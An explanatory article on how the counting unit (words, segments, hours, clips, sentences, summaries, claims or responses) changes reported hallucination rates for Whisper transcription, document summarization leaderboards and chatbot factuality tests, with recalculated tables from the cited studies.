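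The number of words counted in a recording depends partly on how the transcript is edited. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, tested six commercial services on interviews with a control group and with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. One sentence in their data has 15 words and word fragments as spoken, but eight after an editor removes the "um", the stutters and the repetitions. One wrong word is therefore 6.7% of the full sentence or 12.5% of the edited one. On speakers with aphasia, Whisper made significantly fewer errors than Amazon's service with light editing, but significantly more with heavy editing. All six people with aphasia who were asked which version they preferred and answered chose the shortest, though a therapist tracking a patient's recovery may well need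 a transcript that includes every stutter.

Mei and colleagues also calculated pooled and averaged rates. Pooled over all words, the services' error rates were 12% to 17% for speakers with aphasia and 6% to 9% for the control group. The averages of the recordings' rates were four to nine percentage points higher, which means short recordings had higher error rates than long ones.

### 187 segments out of 13,140

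Koenecke and colleagues counted segments instead of words. They took nearly 40 hours of interviews with 437 people from AphasiaBank, the research collection that Mei and colleagues later used, and cut them into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each. They ran the segments through Whisper twice in the spring of 2023. Invented text usually changed between runs, so a program flagged segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the speaker had said. The researchers checked the flagged segments by hand and confirmed hallucinations in 187 of them.

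The paper reports that Whisper hallucinated in 1.4% of segments, which is the share that failed in at least one of two runs. The two runs produced 26,280 transcripts, of which 312, or 1.2%, contained hallucinations. The 1.2% rate applies to someone who transcribes a segment once. The two rates are close because Whisper tended to fail on the same segments in both runs. It failed twice on 125 segments and once on 62. If the runs had been independent, only about two segments would have failed twice.

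Both figures are probably too low, because the method missed any hallucination that was identical in both runs and the researchers did not count the foreign-language text that Whisper sometimes produced from English speech.

The study's best-known figure, that 38% of hallucinations were harmful, is a share of the 312 transcripts, not the 187 segments. The researchers found violent, sexual or stereotyping content in 19% of these transcripts; made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%; and phrases such as "Thank you for watching!" or invented web links in 8%. About 119 transcripts, or 0.45% of all the transcripts, fell into at least one of these groups. The paper asks whether users should accept a 1% chance of a potentially harmful error, which is more than twice the rate found using its own categories.

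These rates are out of date. In December 2023 the researchers ran the 187 segments again, and only 12 still produced hallucinations. An average run in the spring had failed on 156 of them, so chance can't explain the drop. But the repeat test doesn't give the new overall rate, because a changed system may fail on different segments. To check for this, the researchers also ran a random sample of 250 segments and found one new hallucination. The two results suggest an overall rate of about 0.5%, but one case in 250 is compatible with a rate of new failures as high as 2%.

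Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI produced no comparable hallucinations on the 187 segments, which is good evidence that the audio itself did not cause Whisper's hallucinations. But the researchers had selected those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the result is weak evidence of how often the other services hallucinate on segments that Whisper handles well.

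### Did speakers with aphasia fare worse?

The study's main fairness finding was that Whisper hallucinated more often for speakers with aphasia, in 1.7% of their segments compared with 1.2% for the control group. The paper also reports that, on average, segments from speakers with aphasia lasted 15.5 seconds and contained 12 words, while control segments lasted 7.8 seconds and contained 16. Readers can use these averages to recalculate the comparison per word or per second.

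| | Speakers with aphasia | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Segments | 5,335 | 7,805 |
| Segments with a hallucination | 92 | 95 |
| Per 100 segments | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Per 1,000 words spoken | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Per hour of audio | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Per hour of audible speech | 7.1 | 6.7 |

Speakers with aphasia have a somewhat higher error rate per segment and a much higher one per word, but a lower one per hour of audio. In the last row, which excludes pauses, the two groups have nearly the same rate. Pauses averaged 6.8 seconds per segment for speakers with aphasia and 1.3 seconds for the control group.

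The reversal is about as well supported as the original finding. The paper reports that a gap as large as the one per segment would arise by chance about 2% of the time. A simple test of the gap per hour, which runs in the opposite direction, also gives about 2%. Both tests ignore the clustering of hallucinations within speakers, so they probably overstate the evidence.

Words seem the fairest unit for this question. A person with aphasia needs a certain number of words to tell a doctor something, and the extra time they take consists largely of pauses. Those pauses lengthen the recording, so the same number of errors gives a lower hourly rate even though the system has transcribed no more words. A company that pays for transcription by the hour might still prefer the hourly rate if it wants to know how many faulty passages to expect.

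Koenecke and colleagues also compared groups matched on age, education, speaking speed, share of silence and other factors. The appendix gives hallucination rates of 0.02% for speakers with aphasia and 0.006% for those without. In a matched sample of 2,352 segments, either rate would amount to less than one segment, so the figures are almost certainly proportions mislabeled as percentages, and the actual rates are 2% and 0.6%. If so, speakers with aphasia still fared worse per segment when the two groups talked at a similar speed, though the sample is small.

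Researchers also choose how long a segment is. Mei and colleagues joined everything a participant said between two of the interviewer's questions into one segment. These segments averaged 39 seconds for speakers with aphasia and 71 seconds for the control group, so the aphasia group, which had the longer segments in 2024, had the shorter ones in 2026. If the hourly rates in the table applied to these longer segments, about 4% of the aphasia segments and 10.5% of the control segments would contain a hallucination, which would reverse the ranking per segment without any change to Whisper.

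The speaker is another possible unit. The average participant contributed 30 segments, or about five and a half minutes. If everyone had contributed equally, the share of speakers with at least one hallucination could be anywhere from 1.4% to 43%, and would be about 35% if hallucinations were independent.

### Eight transcripts in ten

In October 2024 the Associated Press reported much higher figures in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024). A University of Michigan researcher found hallucinations in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings, an engineer found them in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts, and a developer found them in nearly every one of 26,000 transcripts. The article also cites the study that found 187 hallucinations in more than 13,000 snippets. Schellmann co-wrote that study,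 and the article discloses that the Pulitzer Center helped fund both the study and the article.

The 80% and 1.4% figures are compatible because a meeting is much longer than a snippet. The study's segments lasted about 11 seconds on average. If each has a 1.4% chance of a hallucination and the chances are independent, a recording of 112 segments, or about 20 minutes of speech, has an 80% chance of at least one. At the single-run rate of 1.2%, it takes about 25 minutes of speech to reach 80%, and an hour-long recording has a 98% chance. The Michigan figure and the developer's "nearly every one" are therefore about what the study's rate would predict for recordings of ordinary meeting length.

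The engineer's figure is harder to interpret because its unit is unclear. It could mean that half the files contained a hallucination, which the study's rate would predict if the files were about ten minutes long. It could also mean that half the hours contained one, which implies about 0.7 hallucinations per hour, less than a fifth of the 3.9 per hour in a single run of the study. "Half of 100 hours" sounds far worse than "187 of 13,000", but it may reflect a lower hallucination rate.

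The meetings match the study only roughly. The article gives neither the length of the meetings nor the number of transcripts the Michigan researcher inspected. The three informal samples probably also differ in the version of Whisper and in what counted as a hallucination. Clustering would lower the expected share of faulty transcripts.

Long recordings may also have a higher rate of hallucinations per minute. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows. Barański and colleagues took 80 speech recordings, averaging ten seconds, that Whisper had transcribed correctly, and added noise before them, after them or both. Their software detected hallucinations in 0.3% of the files with one-second additions, 11.9% with ten-second additions and 44.5% with 30-second additions. Silence had nearly the same effect as noise. Public meetings contain plenty of both, whereas Koenecke and colleagues had cut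 their interviews down to single utterances.

This experiment may also help explain a puzzling result in the aphasia data. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses trigger hallucinations, but the recordings with more pauses had fewer hallucinations per hour. Within each group, the segments with hallucinations contained only slightly more silence than the rest (42.4% compared with 40.6% for speakers with aphasia). Perhaps pauses of a few seconds have little effect, and the large effects begin at ten seconds or more.

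### Millions of recordings and 7 million visits

The researchers whom Burke and Schellmann cite said the study's error rate, 1.4% of segments, would lead to "tens of thousands of faulty transcriptions over millions of recordings". That is correct if each recording is as long as a segment, since 1.4% of a million is 14,000. If the recordings last 20 minutes, the same rate gives about 800,000 faulty transcripts per million. The published estimate is therefore too low, probably by a wide margin, for anything longer than a voice message.

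The article also reports that a Whisper-based tool from Nabla that drafts doctors' notes had transcribed an estimated 7 million medical visits. It doesn't multiply this number by an error rate, but many readers will have. A rate of 1.2% gives about 83,000 visits with a hallucination. This calculation treats each visit as one segment, but a 15-minute visit contains about 82. If the segment rate did apply, anywhere from 83,000 to 6.8 million visits would contain a hallucination, depending on how the hallucinations cluster. If they were independent, the number would be 4.4 million.

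None of these figures is a good estimate of what happened. Nabla had tuned its model on medical language, and OpenAI's own service had improved by December 2023. An invented sentence in a transcript may also never reach the note, because the tool summarizes the conversation and the doctor must approve the result. Nabla erases the original audio, so nobody can count the actual errors. The calculation shows only that the choice of unit can by itself change the estimate eightyfold.

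Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, note that such tools are now used in millions of patient visits. They argue for more principled audits, which they compare to the monitoring of products already on the market. Such audits could provide the missing error rate per visit, measured on actual visits.

### Audio without speech

Word error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of words spoken, so it is undefined for a recording with no speech. For these recordings, researchers instead report the share of clips that fail, counting any text the system produces as a failure. The advantage is that nobody has to judge whether a phrase resembles what the speaker said.

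Several groups have run Whisper large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 clips of drilling, sirens, air conditioners and other city sounds, each at most four seconds long. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) reported that Whisper produced text for almost every clip. *AURA* (Shankar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported one rate that counts stray punctuation as text and one that doesn't. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) counted only the text left after Whisper's built-in filter, which discards a transcript if the model's estimated probability of "no speech" is above 60%.

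| What counts as a hallucination | Source | Share of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Any text | *Calm-Whisper* | 99.97% |
| Any text, including punctuation alone | *AURA* | 98.00% |
| Any text except punctuation alone | *AURA* | 89.18% |
| Any text that passes Whisper's filter | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 76.08% |
| More than five tokens | *Calm-Whisper* | 8.5% |

All five rates are shares of clips, so they differ because of the settings and the definition of an error. The rate drops most when only outputs of more than five tokens count as errors. For 55.2% of the clips, Whisper's entire output was the word "so". A stray "so" in the transcript of a factory recording does little harm, and 8.5% is probably closer to the share of clips whose text would mislead anyone, though that is still high for recordings in which nobody speaks.

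The rate varies with the sounds tested. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that Whisper, with its filter on, produced text for 44.25% of clips from a collection of everyday sounds and 21.35% from a third collection. Barański and colleagues tested over 300,000 files without speech and got text for 40.3%. About a quarter of these hallucinations were "thank you", and a tenth were "thanks for watching", which the researchers attribute to training on video subtitles.

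The clip has the same weakness as the segment, because its length is arbitrary. Barański and colleagues cut and joined 200 of their files to make clips of fixed lengths. Converting their results from a per-clip to a per-hour rate changes which length looks worst.

| Clip length | Share of clips with text | Clips with text per hour of audio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% | 1,876 |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 42 |
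| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 49 |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 75 |

The 30-second clips have the highest rate of invented text per clip, but the one-second clips have a rate 25 times higher than theirs per hour. An engineer trying to reduce invented text would do well to avoid sending Whisper very short clips of noise, even though the rate per clip makes them look slightly safer than the longest ones.

#### Measures that disagree about the best system

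A system can do well on speech and badly on audio without speech, or the reverse. In the tests by Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, the small version of Whisper wrote text for 12.33% of the city clips, while large-v3 did so for 76.08%. On the harder of two sets of audiobook recordings, the small version had a word error rate of 8.38% and large-v3 had 5.87%. The larger model is the better choice for dictation but could be a poor one for a security recording that is mostly street noise.

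Some remedies also look good by only one measure. When Wang and colleagues used only noise to retrain the whole part of Whisper that writes the text, the hallucination rate on city sounds fell to 0.01%, but the word error rate on speech rose to 100%. Retraining only three small components gave a hallucination rate of 15.51% and barely changed the word error rate, which rose from 2.12% to 2.19%.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's strongest correction reduced the share of city-sound clips with text from 76.08% to 0.87%, but discarded 10.5% of clips of clear speech. A gentler version left text in 2.74% of the city clips and discarded 2.86% of the speech clips.

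Barański and colleagues compared ways to reduce hallucinations on mixtures of speech and noise. Removing loops and a list of common invented phrases brought detected hallucinations down to 0.0%, with a word error rate of 17.1%. Cutting out the noise beforehand left hallucinations in 0.2% of files but gave a word error rate of only 8.0%. The 0.0% means little because the detector looked only for loops and phrases from the same list, so any other hallucinations were neither removed nor counted.

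#### Newer systems and harder speech

*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) covers two newer systems, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, which combine speech input with a large language model. Its hallucination rates are shares of utterances. They were consistently low on VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, and reached 20% on CallHome, a collection of noisier telephone conversations.

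That 20% is not directly comparable with the 1.2% from AphasiaBank. The unit is much the same, but the audio and the definition differ. For the 20% figure, the researchers labeled a small sample by hand and used it to set thresholds for word error rate and a score for changes in meaning, which then labeled the rest automatically. A badly garbled transcript could pass those thresholds without containing an invented sentence.

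Even the word error rate depends heavily on how much silence testers leave in the recordings. Shankar and colleagues tested Whisper-large-v3 on 1,469 segments of TED talks, 314 of which contained no words. Testers normally discard such segments. The word error rate was 3.8% on the segments with speech and 12.4% on the full set. The wordless segments added insertions to the numerator and nothing to the denominator, so they accounted for more than two-thirds of all the errors.

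Retraining the whole model on similar talks lowered the word error rate on the full set by about a third, to 8.2%. On the segments with speech, the rate fell by only about a tenth, from 3.8% to 3.4%. Most of the improvement came from the model learning to output nothing when there was no speech, which helps people who transcribe whole recordings but makes little difference to those who have already cut out the silence.

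## Sentences and whole documents in summarization

A recording has a more or less fixed correct transcript, but a document can have many good summaries. Testers therefore check whether the source supports each statement in a summary, not whether the statement is true. If an article mentions "the mayor" and the summary adds the mayor's correct name, the name usually counts as a hallucination because the article doesn't contain it. A mistake that the summary repeats from the article doesn't count as one.

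Early studies, such as Maynez and colleagues' *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), collected human judgments of news summaries written by programs that predate today's chatbots. Later datasets cover large language models. Some of them label parts of a summary as well as the whole, so readers can calculate error rates per part or per summary.

### From marked words to a verdict

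In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had six language models write nearly 18,000 texts from supplied material, including summaries of 943 news articles. Two annotators independently marked every span that contradicted the material or had no basis in it, and a third person reviewed the cases where they differed considerably. A text with at least one marked span counts as hallucinated.

The news articles come from two collections, an older one from CNN and the Daily Mail and one of more recent stories. The published counts give three different rates for each collection.

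| | CNN/Daily Mail | Recent news |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 3,768 | 1,890 |
| Average length in words | 124 | 89 |
| Summaries with a marked span | 1,165 | 521 |
| Marked spans | 1,474 | 598 |
| Share of summaries affected | 30.9% | 27.6% |
| Spans per summary | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Spans per 1,000 words | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Niu and colleagues write that the models did not hallucinate more on recent news, which is true per summary, but the rate per word was about 13% higher. Both gaps are small, and all six models summarized the same articles, so neither gap is strong evidence about recent news.

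For news summaries, the six models rank in the same order by affected summaries, by hallucinated spans and by spans per word. Affected summaries had 1.2 spans on average, so counting spans adds little information. The rankings by affected texts and by spans differ when we include RAGTruth's other tasks, answering questions and describing businesses from structured data. Llama-2-13B had at least one hallucination in 56.6% of its texts, compared with 61.8% of Llama-2-7B's 2,965 texts, but it had more spans (3,799 compared with 3,302). Of the six models, Mistral-7B had the highest share of affected texts (65.9%), and Llama-2-13B had the most spans.

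*TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) labeled sentences instead of spans. Five models summarized 100 transcripts of broadcast interviews and city council meetings, with three topics per transcript and a requested limit of 50 words. Linguists judged whether the transcript stated or implied each sentence. A summary counted as faulty if any of its sentences failed.

The summaries averaged 2.7 sentences. Across the five models, an average of 17.5% of sentences and 37.2% of summaries on the interviews' main topics were faulty. If errors were independent, about 40% of summaries would have been faulty, so the errors clustered only slightly. For marginal topics, which the interviews barely covered, 27.8% of sentences and 46.0% of summaries were faulty. Independent errors would have made 58% of summaries faulty, assuming the same average length, so these errors clustered more. One likely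 reason is that models with little material to summarize filled in from their own knowledge, as Tang and colleagues observed, and could then get every sentence wrong.

*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies the same at-least-one rule to RAGTruth's answers to questions and acknowledges that the resulting label ignores the type and severity of each error. Converting sentence labels to token labels adds errors that no annotator marked. *CORTEX* (2026) marks every token in a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated for a dataset that had only sentence labels. In the invented summary of the factory fire, this would raise the token error rate from 2% to about 6.7%, although only 8 tokens were wrong.

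### What Vectara's leaderboard counts

Vectara, a software company, publishes a widely used ranking of language models by how often they hallucinate when they summarize a document. A judge model called HHEM compares each summary with the original document and scores it from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals don't count as hallucinations, but the ranking lists each model's answer rate separately.

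The first version of Vectara's hallucination leaderboard used 1,000 short documents, mostly from the CNN/Daily Mail collection. The rates counted only the 831 documents that every model summarized. Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard* preserves the results of August 12, 2025, when the leading model had a rate of 0.6%, or five summaries. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort ranked 13th with 1.4%, or about twelve summaries. A gap of about seven summaries could be chance, and Vectara gave the close scores at the top as one reason for a new test.

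Vectara launched the later version in late 2025. It has 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex texts, such as an extract from a technical manual on how a device starts up.

| Model | First version, August 2025 | Later version, at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |
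| GPT-5 | 1.4% or 4.9%, depending on reasoning effort | over 10% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite moved from outside the top 40 to first place, even though its rate rose slightly. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Vectara has since added newer ones, and the leaderboard covered more than 100 models by May 2026, according to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*.

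Vectara kept the same unit of counting in both versions but changed the articles, the instructions and the judge, so the rise in gpt-oss-120b's rate from 2.4% to over 10% doesn't necessarily mean that the model became worse. The new instructions limit a summary to 20% of the article's length and tell the model to decline if it can't summarize the text. The first version used HHEM-2.1 as its judge, while DEV.co lists HHEM-2.3 for the current one. Because of these changes, we can't tell from the two columns how much of the rise came from longer articles.

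#### How far to trust the judge

Vectara's *HHEM-2.1* reports that the first version's judge had an F1 score over 30% higher than GPT-4's at detecting hallucinations in RAGTruth. F1 combines missed errors and false alarms in one number, so it doesn't show whether the leaderboard's rates are too high or too low.

Other automatic judges have wrongly flagged sound summaries or missed faulty ones. In RAGTruth, a prompted GPT-4-turbo caught 97.6% of the faulty news summaries, but only 31.5% of the summaries it flagged were faulty, so it flagged about three times as many as the human annotators did. In TofuEval, GPT-4 missed 69% of the faulty summaries about the main topics of interviews. These judges are old, and the two studies used different prompts, but a hallucination rate from an automatic judge depends on the judge as well as on the model under test.

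The unit also affects how accurately a model judges summaries. On the main topics of council meetings, GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 56.6% (50% is no better than guessing) when it judged whole summaries, and 74.7% when it judged one sentence at a time and Tang and colleagues combined the verdicts. HHEM also gives one score per summary, but it is a specialized model and may not have the same weakness.

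Judging summaries sentence by sentence also lets false alarms accumulate. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 1.4% of sound sentences about the interviews' main topics and 3.5% of sound summaries, which were two or three sentences long. If false alarms were independent and occurred at the same 1.4% rate per sentence, GPT-4 would wrongly flag about half of all sound 50-sentence summaries.

### Longer summaries, longer articles and harder material

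Vectara reports higher hallucination rates for longer articles and for more complex ones. Longer summaries may partly explain the first result. Summaries can be up to 20% of the article's length, so a 500-word article allows 100 words, or about five sentences, while a 5,000-word article allows about 50 sentences. If a model got 0.5% of its sentences wrong regardless of the article, and errors were independent, 2.5% of the short summaries and 22% of the long ones would contain at least one error. For the longest articles, at about 24,000 words, a summary of the maximum length would have a 70% chance of containing an error. Models may write much less than the limit allows, so the actual effect could be smaller.

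RAGTruth sorts its news articles into three groups by length, and the average number of marked spans per summary rises from 0.29 for the shortest articles to 0.36 and then 0.44 for the longest. But longer articles may also get longer summaries. The CNN/Daily Mail articles were on average 76% longer than the recent news articles, and their summaries were 39% longer. The CNN/Daily Mail summaries had 24% more marked spans each but 11% fewer per word, so the longer summaries could account for the whole increase. The comparison is imperfect because the two collections also differ in the age of the news and probably in style.

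A long summary may still have a higher error rate per sentence. Niu and colleagues found that hallucinations were significantly more likely toward the end of a news summary, though they don't say why.

The best evidence on difficulty comes from TofuEval, because the models wrote about main and marginal topics from the same transcripts and under the same length limit. The average sentence error rate was about ten percentage points higher on marginal topics than on main ones for interviews, and it rose from 14.4% to 27.8% for council meetings. Longer summaries can't explain these increases, because the rate is per sentence. The difference in Vectara's error rates between simple and complex articles may well reflect a similar effect, but those rates are per summary, so differences in summary length could also contribute.

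Vectara could separate the three effects by publishing the number of unsupported sentences alongside the number of faulty summaries for each group of articles.

### When a shorter summary looks safer

Suppose two systems each get 3% of their sentences wrong, with independent errors, but one writes half as many sentences as the other. The source contains 25 facts that a good summary should include, and each sentence covers two of them.

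| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences per summary | 10 | 5 |
| Sentence error rate | 3% | 3% |
| Summaries with an error | 26% | 14% |
| Important facts covered | 20 | 10 |
| Omission rate | 20% | 60% |

System B looks nearly twice as reliable per summary, but its sentences are no more accurate than System A's. A reader who needed the other ten facts could ask System B for a second summary. The two summaries together would have ten sentences and a 26% chance of at least one error, the same as one summary from System A.

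Something similar happened in TofuEval with three sizes of WizardLM. The error rates below cover only the main topics of council meetings, while the lengths and completeness scores cover all topics.

| | 7B | 13B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sentences | 21.3% | 15.8% | 13.7% |
| Faulty summaries | 35.6% | 41.3% | 31.5% |
| Average length in words | 51 | 73 | 66 |
| Completeness, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

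The smallest model had a higher error rate per sentence than the 13B model but a lower one per summary. Its summaries were about 30% shorter and left out more. With only about 110 summaries per model, the 5.7-point gap in the per-summary rate is well within the margin of error.

The choice of unit also affects one of the study's main conclusions. Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models don't necessarily write more accurate summaries, partly because a larger share of council meeting summaries were faulty for WizardLM-13B than for WizardLM-7B (43.6% compared with 41.0% over all topics). Measured by sentence, size helped this family of models, at least up to 13B. The 13B model was more accurate than the 7B model for both kinds of topic and both kinds of transcript. The 30B model was at least as accurate as the 13B model in three of those four comparisons and 0.8 points worse in the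 other.

Two models on the first version of Vectara's leaderboard also change places when faulty summaries are counted per word written instead of per summary. Claude 4 Sonnet hallucinated in 4.5% of its summaries, which averaged 116 words. One version of Gemini 1.5 Flash hallucinated in 3.4%, but its summaries averaged 59 words. Claude therefore wrote about 2,600 words for every faulty summary and Gemini about 1,700. The difference between their per-summary rates amounts to only about nine summaries out of 831, and the leaderboard doesn't report how many errors each faulty summary contained.

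Length explains only part of the differences between models, however. Tang and colleagues found a weak correlation (0.18) between the average length of a model's summaries and the share that were faulty. Flan-T5-large, an old model, wrote the shortest summaries on Vectara's August 2025 list, averaging 21 words, yet 18.3% of them contained hallucinations. Shorter summaries are not always less complete, either. In TofuEval, GPT-3.5-Turbo's summaries of council meetings averaged 53 words and scored 0.74 for completeness, while Vicuna-7B's averaged 72 words and scored 0.72.

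#### Counting what is missing

None of the rates on Vectara's leaderboard measures omissions. The leaderboard also lists average summary length, but this gives only a rough indication of how much was left out, because summaries of the same length can cover different amounts of the source.

Dividing the missing facts by the number of sentences in the summary wouldn't help, because padding the summary would lower the score. System A would have 0.5 omissions per sentence and System B would have 3, but adding five sentences that contain no facts to System B's summary would halve its score to 1.5. An empty summary would have no score, because there would be no sentences to divide by. If the denominator is the 25 important facts in the source, padding doesn't change the omission rate, and an empty summary has a rate of 100%.

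Deciding which facts belong in that denominator is difficult. Tang and colleagues made it easier by giving each summary a topic and counting a summary as complete if it included everything the transcript said about that topic. A general summary has no such boundary. In its first instructions, Vectara asked for "the core pieces of information", and two careful readers could disagree about which those are. Under the 20% limit, a summary of a long article must also leave out most of the details, so an omission rate based on every fact in the article would mostly measure how closely the model kept to the limit. Somebody has to list the important facts before the test, as researchers sometimes do for clinical summaries.

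### Correcting sentences and approving summaries

A sentence error rate is more useful to someone who will edit the summaries. It comes from labels that show where the errors are, indicates how many corrections to expect, and allows a fairer comparison between systems that write at different lengths. Its weaknesses are that a system can pack more statements into each sentence and that some errors appear only when a reader puts two sentences together. Tang and colleagues did not ask their annotators to label these cross-sentence errors, so their rates exclude them.

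Annotators also agree less often on smaller units. Niu and colleagues' annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a text contained a hallucination, but only 78.8% of the time on which spans were hallucinated. Human checking may therefore give more consistent verdicts on whole summaries than on spans, even if those verdicts are less informative.

A document error rate is more useful to someone who wants to publish or forward summaries without editing them. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarized the main topics of council meetings, 4.4% of its sentences were wrong, but 10.9% of its summaries contained an error. A local newsletter that published those summaries unedited would need to correct about one in nine.

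A document error rate can exaggerate an improvement if it leaves out the summaries that a system withholds. Niu and colleagues used a hallucination detector to choose between the texts of two weak models on 450 tasks, a third of them news summaries. Choosing at random gave a hallucination in 52.4% of texts. Choosing the text with fewer detected errors lowered the rate to 41.1%, and accepting only texts with no detected errors lowered it to 19.3% but left 122 tasks without any text. The two detector-based rules each produced about 265 texts without hallucinations, so the stricter one lowered the rate further only by withholding faulty texts. That is still worth doing if a wrong summary is worse than none.

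## Claims, responses and refusals in chatbot factuality figures

A chatbot's answer often has no source document, so testers compare it with whatever facts they can look up. Answers also vary in length, and a chatbot can decline to answer. Testers therefore have to decide which statements to count and how to treat a response that contains none.

### Splitting an answer into claims

The usual method goes back to FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. They had language models write biographies, then split each biography into single-fact statements and calculated the share that a reference source supported. Today a language model usually does both the splitting and the checking. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the new model's safety tests, describes one such procedure. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 first lists all the factual claims in an answer that are relevant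 to the question. Other copies of o3 then receive the claims in batches of ten, search the web, and mark each one true, false or unsure.

The error rate depends on how finely the splitter divides the text into claims. The sentence "Ada Lovelace was an English mathematician who was born in London in 1816" has one mistake, since she was born in 1815. Its error rate is 100% if it counts as a single claim, 50% if it is split into her profession and her birth, and 25% if it is split into four facts (English, mathematician, London, 1816). Each split produces one false claim, so the share of responses with at least one false claim and the mean number of false claims per response stay the same.

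Splitting responses into smaller units can also change which of two chatbots looks better. Suppose each chatbot writes ten sentences with four facts per sentence. The first gets one fact wrong in each of two sentences, and the second invents all four facts in one sentence. The first then has the higher error rate per sentence (20% versus 10%) but the lower error rate per fact (5% versus 10%).

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed rules instead of a language model to split text into claims, because a language model may split the same answer differently each time. The program starts a new claim at punctuation marks and at common words such as "was". It would divide "The first Carolingian king was Clovis" after "king", and only the second piece would count as false, which gives an error rate of 50%. A human would probably count the sentence as one false claim, which gives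 an error rate of 100%.

One study put factual questions in four languages to four small open models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 then labeled each claim in the answers as correct or incorrect, using a Wikipedia page. Of the 4,873 answers in the final dataset, 60.4% contained at least one false claim, and in those answers an average of 49.8% of the claims were false. Multiplying these figures gives an average of about 30% false claims per answer across the whole dataset. If errors were independent, a 30% error rate and an average of 4.26 claims per answer would put at least one false claim in about 78% of answers. The observed share was only 60.4%, so false claims clustered in particular answers.

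The gap between models is also wider when errors are counted by claim rather than by answer. Gemma-3-4b made a false claim in 76.9% of its answers and Llama 3.1 8B in 48.8%, a ratio of 1.6. But a larger share of the claims in Gemma's faulty answers were false, so its average claim error rate was about 52%, or 2.5 times Llama's 21%.

These rates don't show how often chatbots err in ordinary use, because the questions came from a set designed for detecting hallucinations and the models were small even for 2025. The 60.4% may still be too low for the answers the models originally gave. Dentan and colleagues kept an answer only if GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed on every claim in it, and long answers offer more chances to disagree. The removed answers averaged 8.5 claims, twice as many as the ones that remained. The paper gives the average for removed answers as 5.30, but that is the average for all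 6,448 answers before filtering.

### GPT-5: 65% or 78% fewer errors

In August 2025 OpenAI tested GPT-5 on questions representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web search available. It compared gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, with o3, and the faster gpt-5-main with GPT-4o. A grading model with web access checked the answers for minor and major factual errors. The first three rows below come from a chart in the system card, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, and the last row follows from the first and third.

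| | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with any error | 4.5% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 12.9% |
| Responses with a major error | 4.8% | 22.0% | 11.6% | 20.6% |
| Correct claims per response | 7.2 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| False claims per response | 0.34 | 1.12 | 0.63 | 1.01 |

From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the error rate fell by 65% per claim and by 78% per response. The number of false claims per response, which OpenAI does not report, fell by 70%. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the same three measures fell by 26%, 44% and 38%. A writer could accurately say that gpt-5-main reduced errors by a quarter or by nearly half, depending on whether the rate is per claim or per response.

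The two published rates also count different errors. The rate per claim includes minor errors, while the rate per response counts only major ones. gpt-5-thinking can therefore have almost the same rate by both units, even though its responses contain about 7.5 claims each. If any error counted and errors were independent, about 70% of o3's responses and 29% of gpt-5-thinking's would contain an error, a fall of 58%. The reported fall is larger, at 78%, probably because major errors fell more steeply than minor ones.

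Shorter answers explain part of gpt-5-main's improvement. Per response, it made about 16% fewer claims than GPT-4o and 0.9 fewer correct claims. OpenAI's published count of correct claims is useful because neither error rate shows this loss.

Of the two older models, o3 has a slightly lower error rate per claim than GPT-4o, but a larger share of o3's responses contain a major error. Both gaps are small, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of responses it tested, so the gaps are weak evidence about which model was more reliable.

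Human reviewers agreed with the grading model's verdicts on the claims it had extracted 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to have correctly spotted an error that the humans had missed. But a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%. The comparison between models is more reliable than the rates themselves, provided that the grader makes similar mistakes with each model.

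#### The same unit with other questions

OpenAI also measured errors per claim on public questions from FActScore, which asks for biographies, and LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about objects and concepts. Its chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows rates from 0.6% to 5.7% for five models, and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows rates from 0.8% to 37.7% for seven models. Biographies had the highest error rate for every model in both charts.

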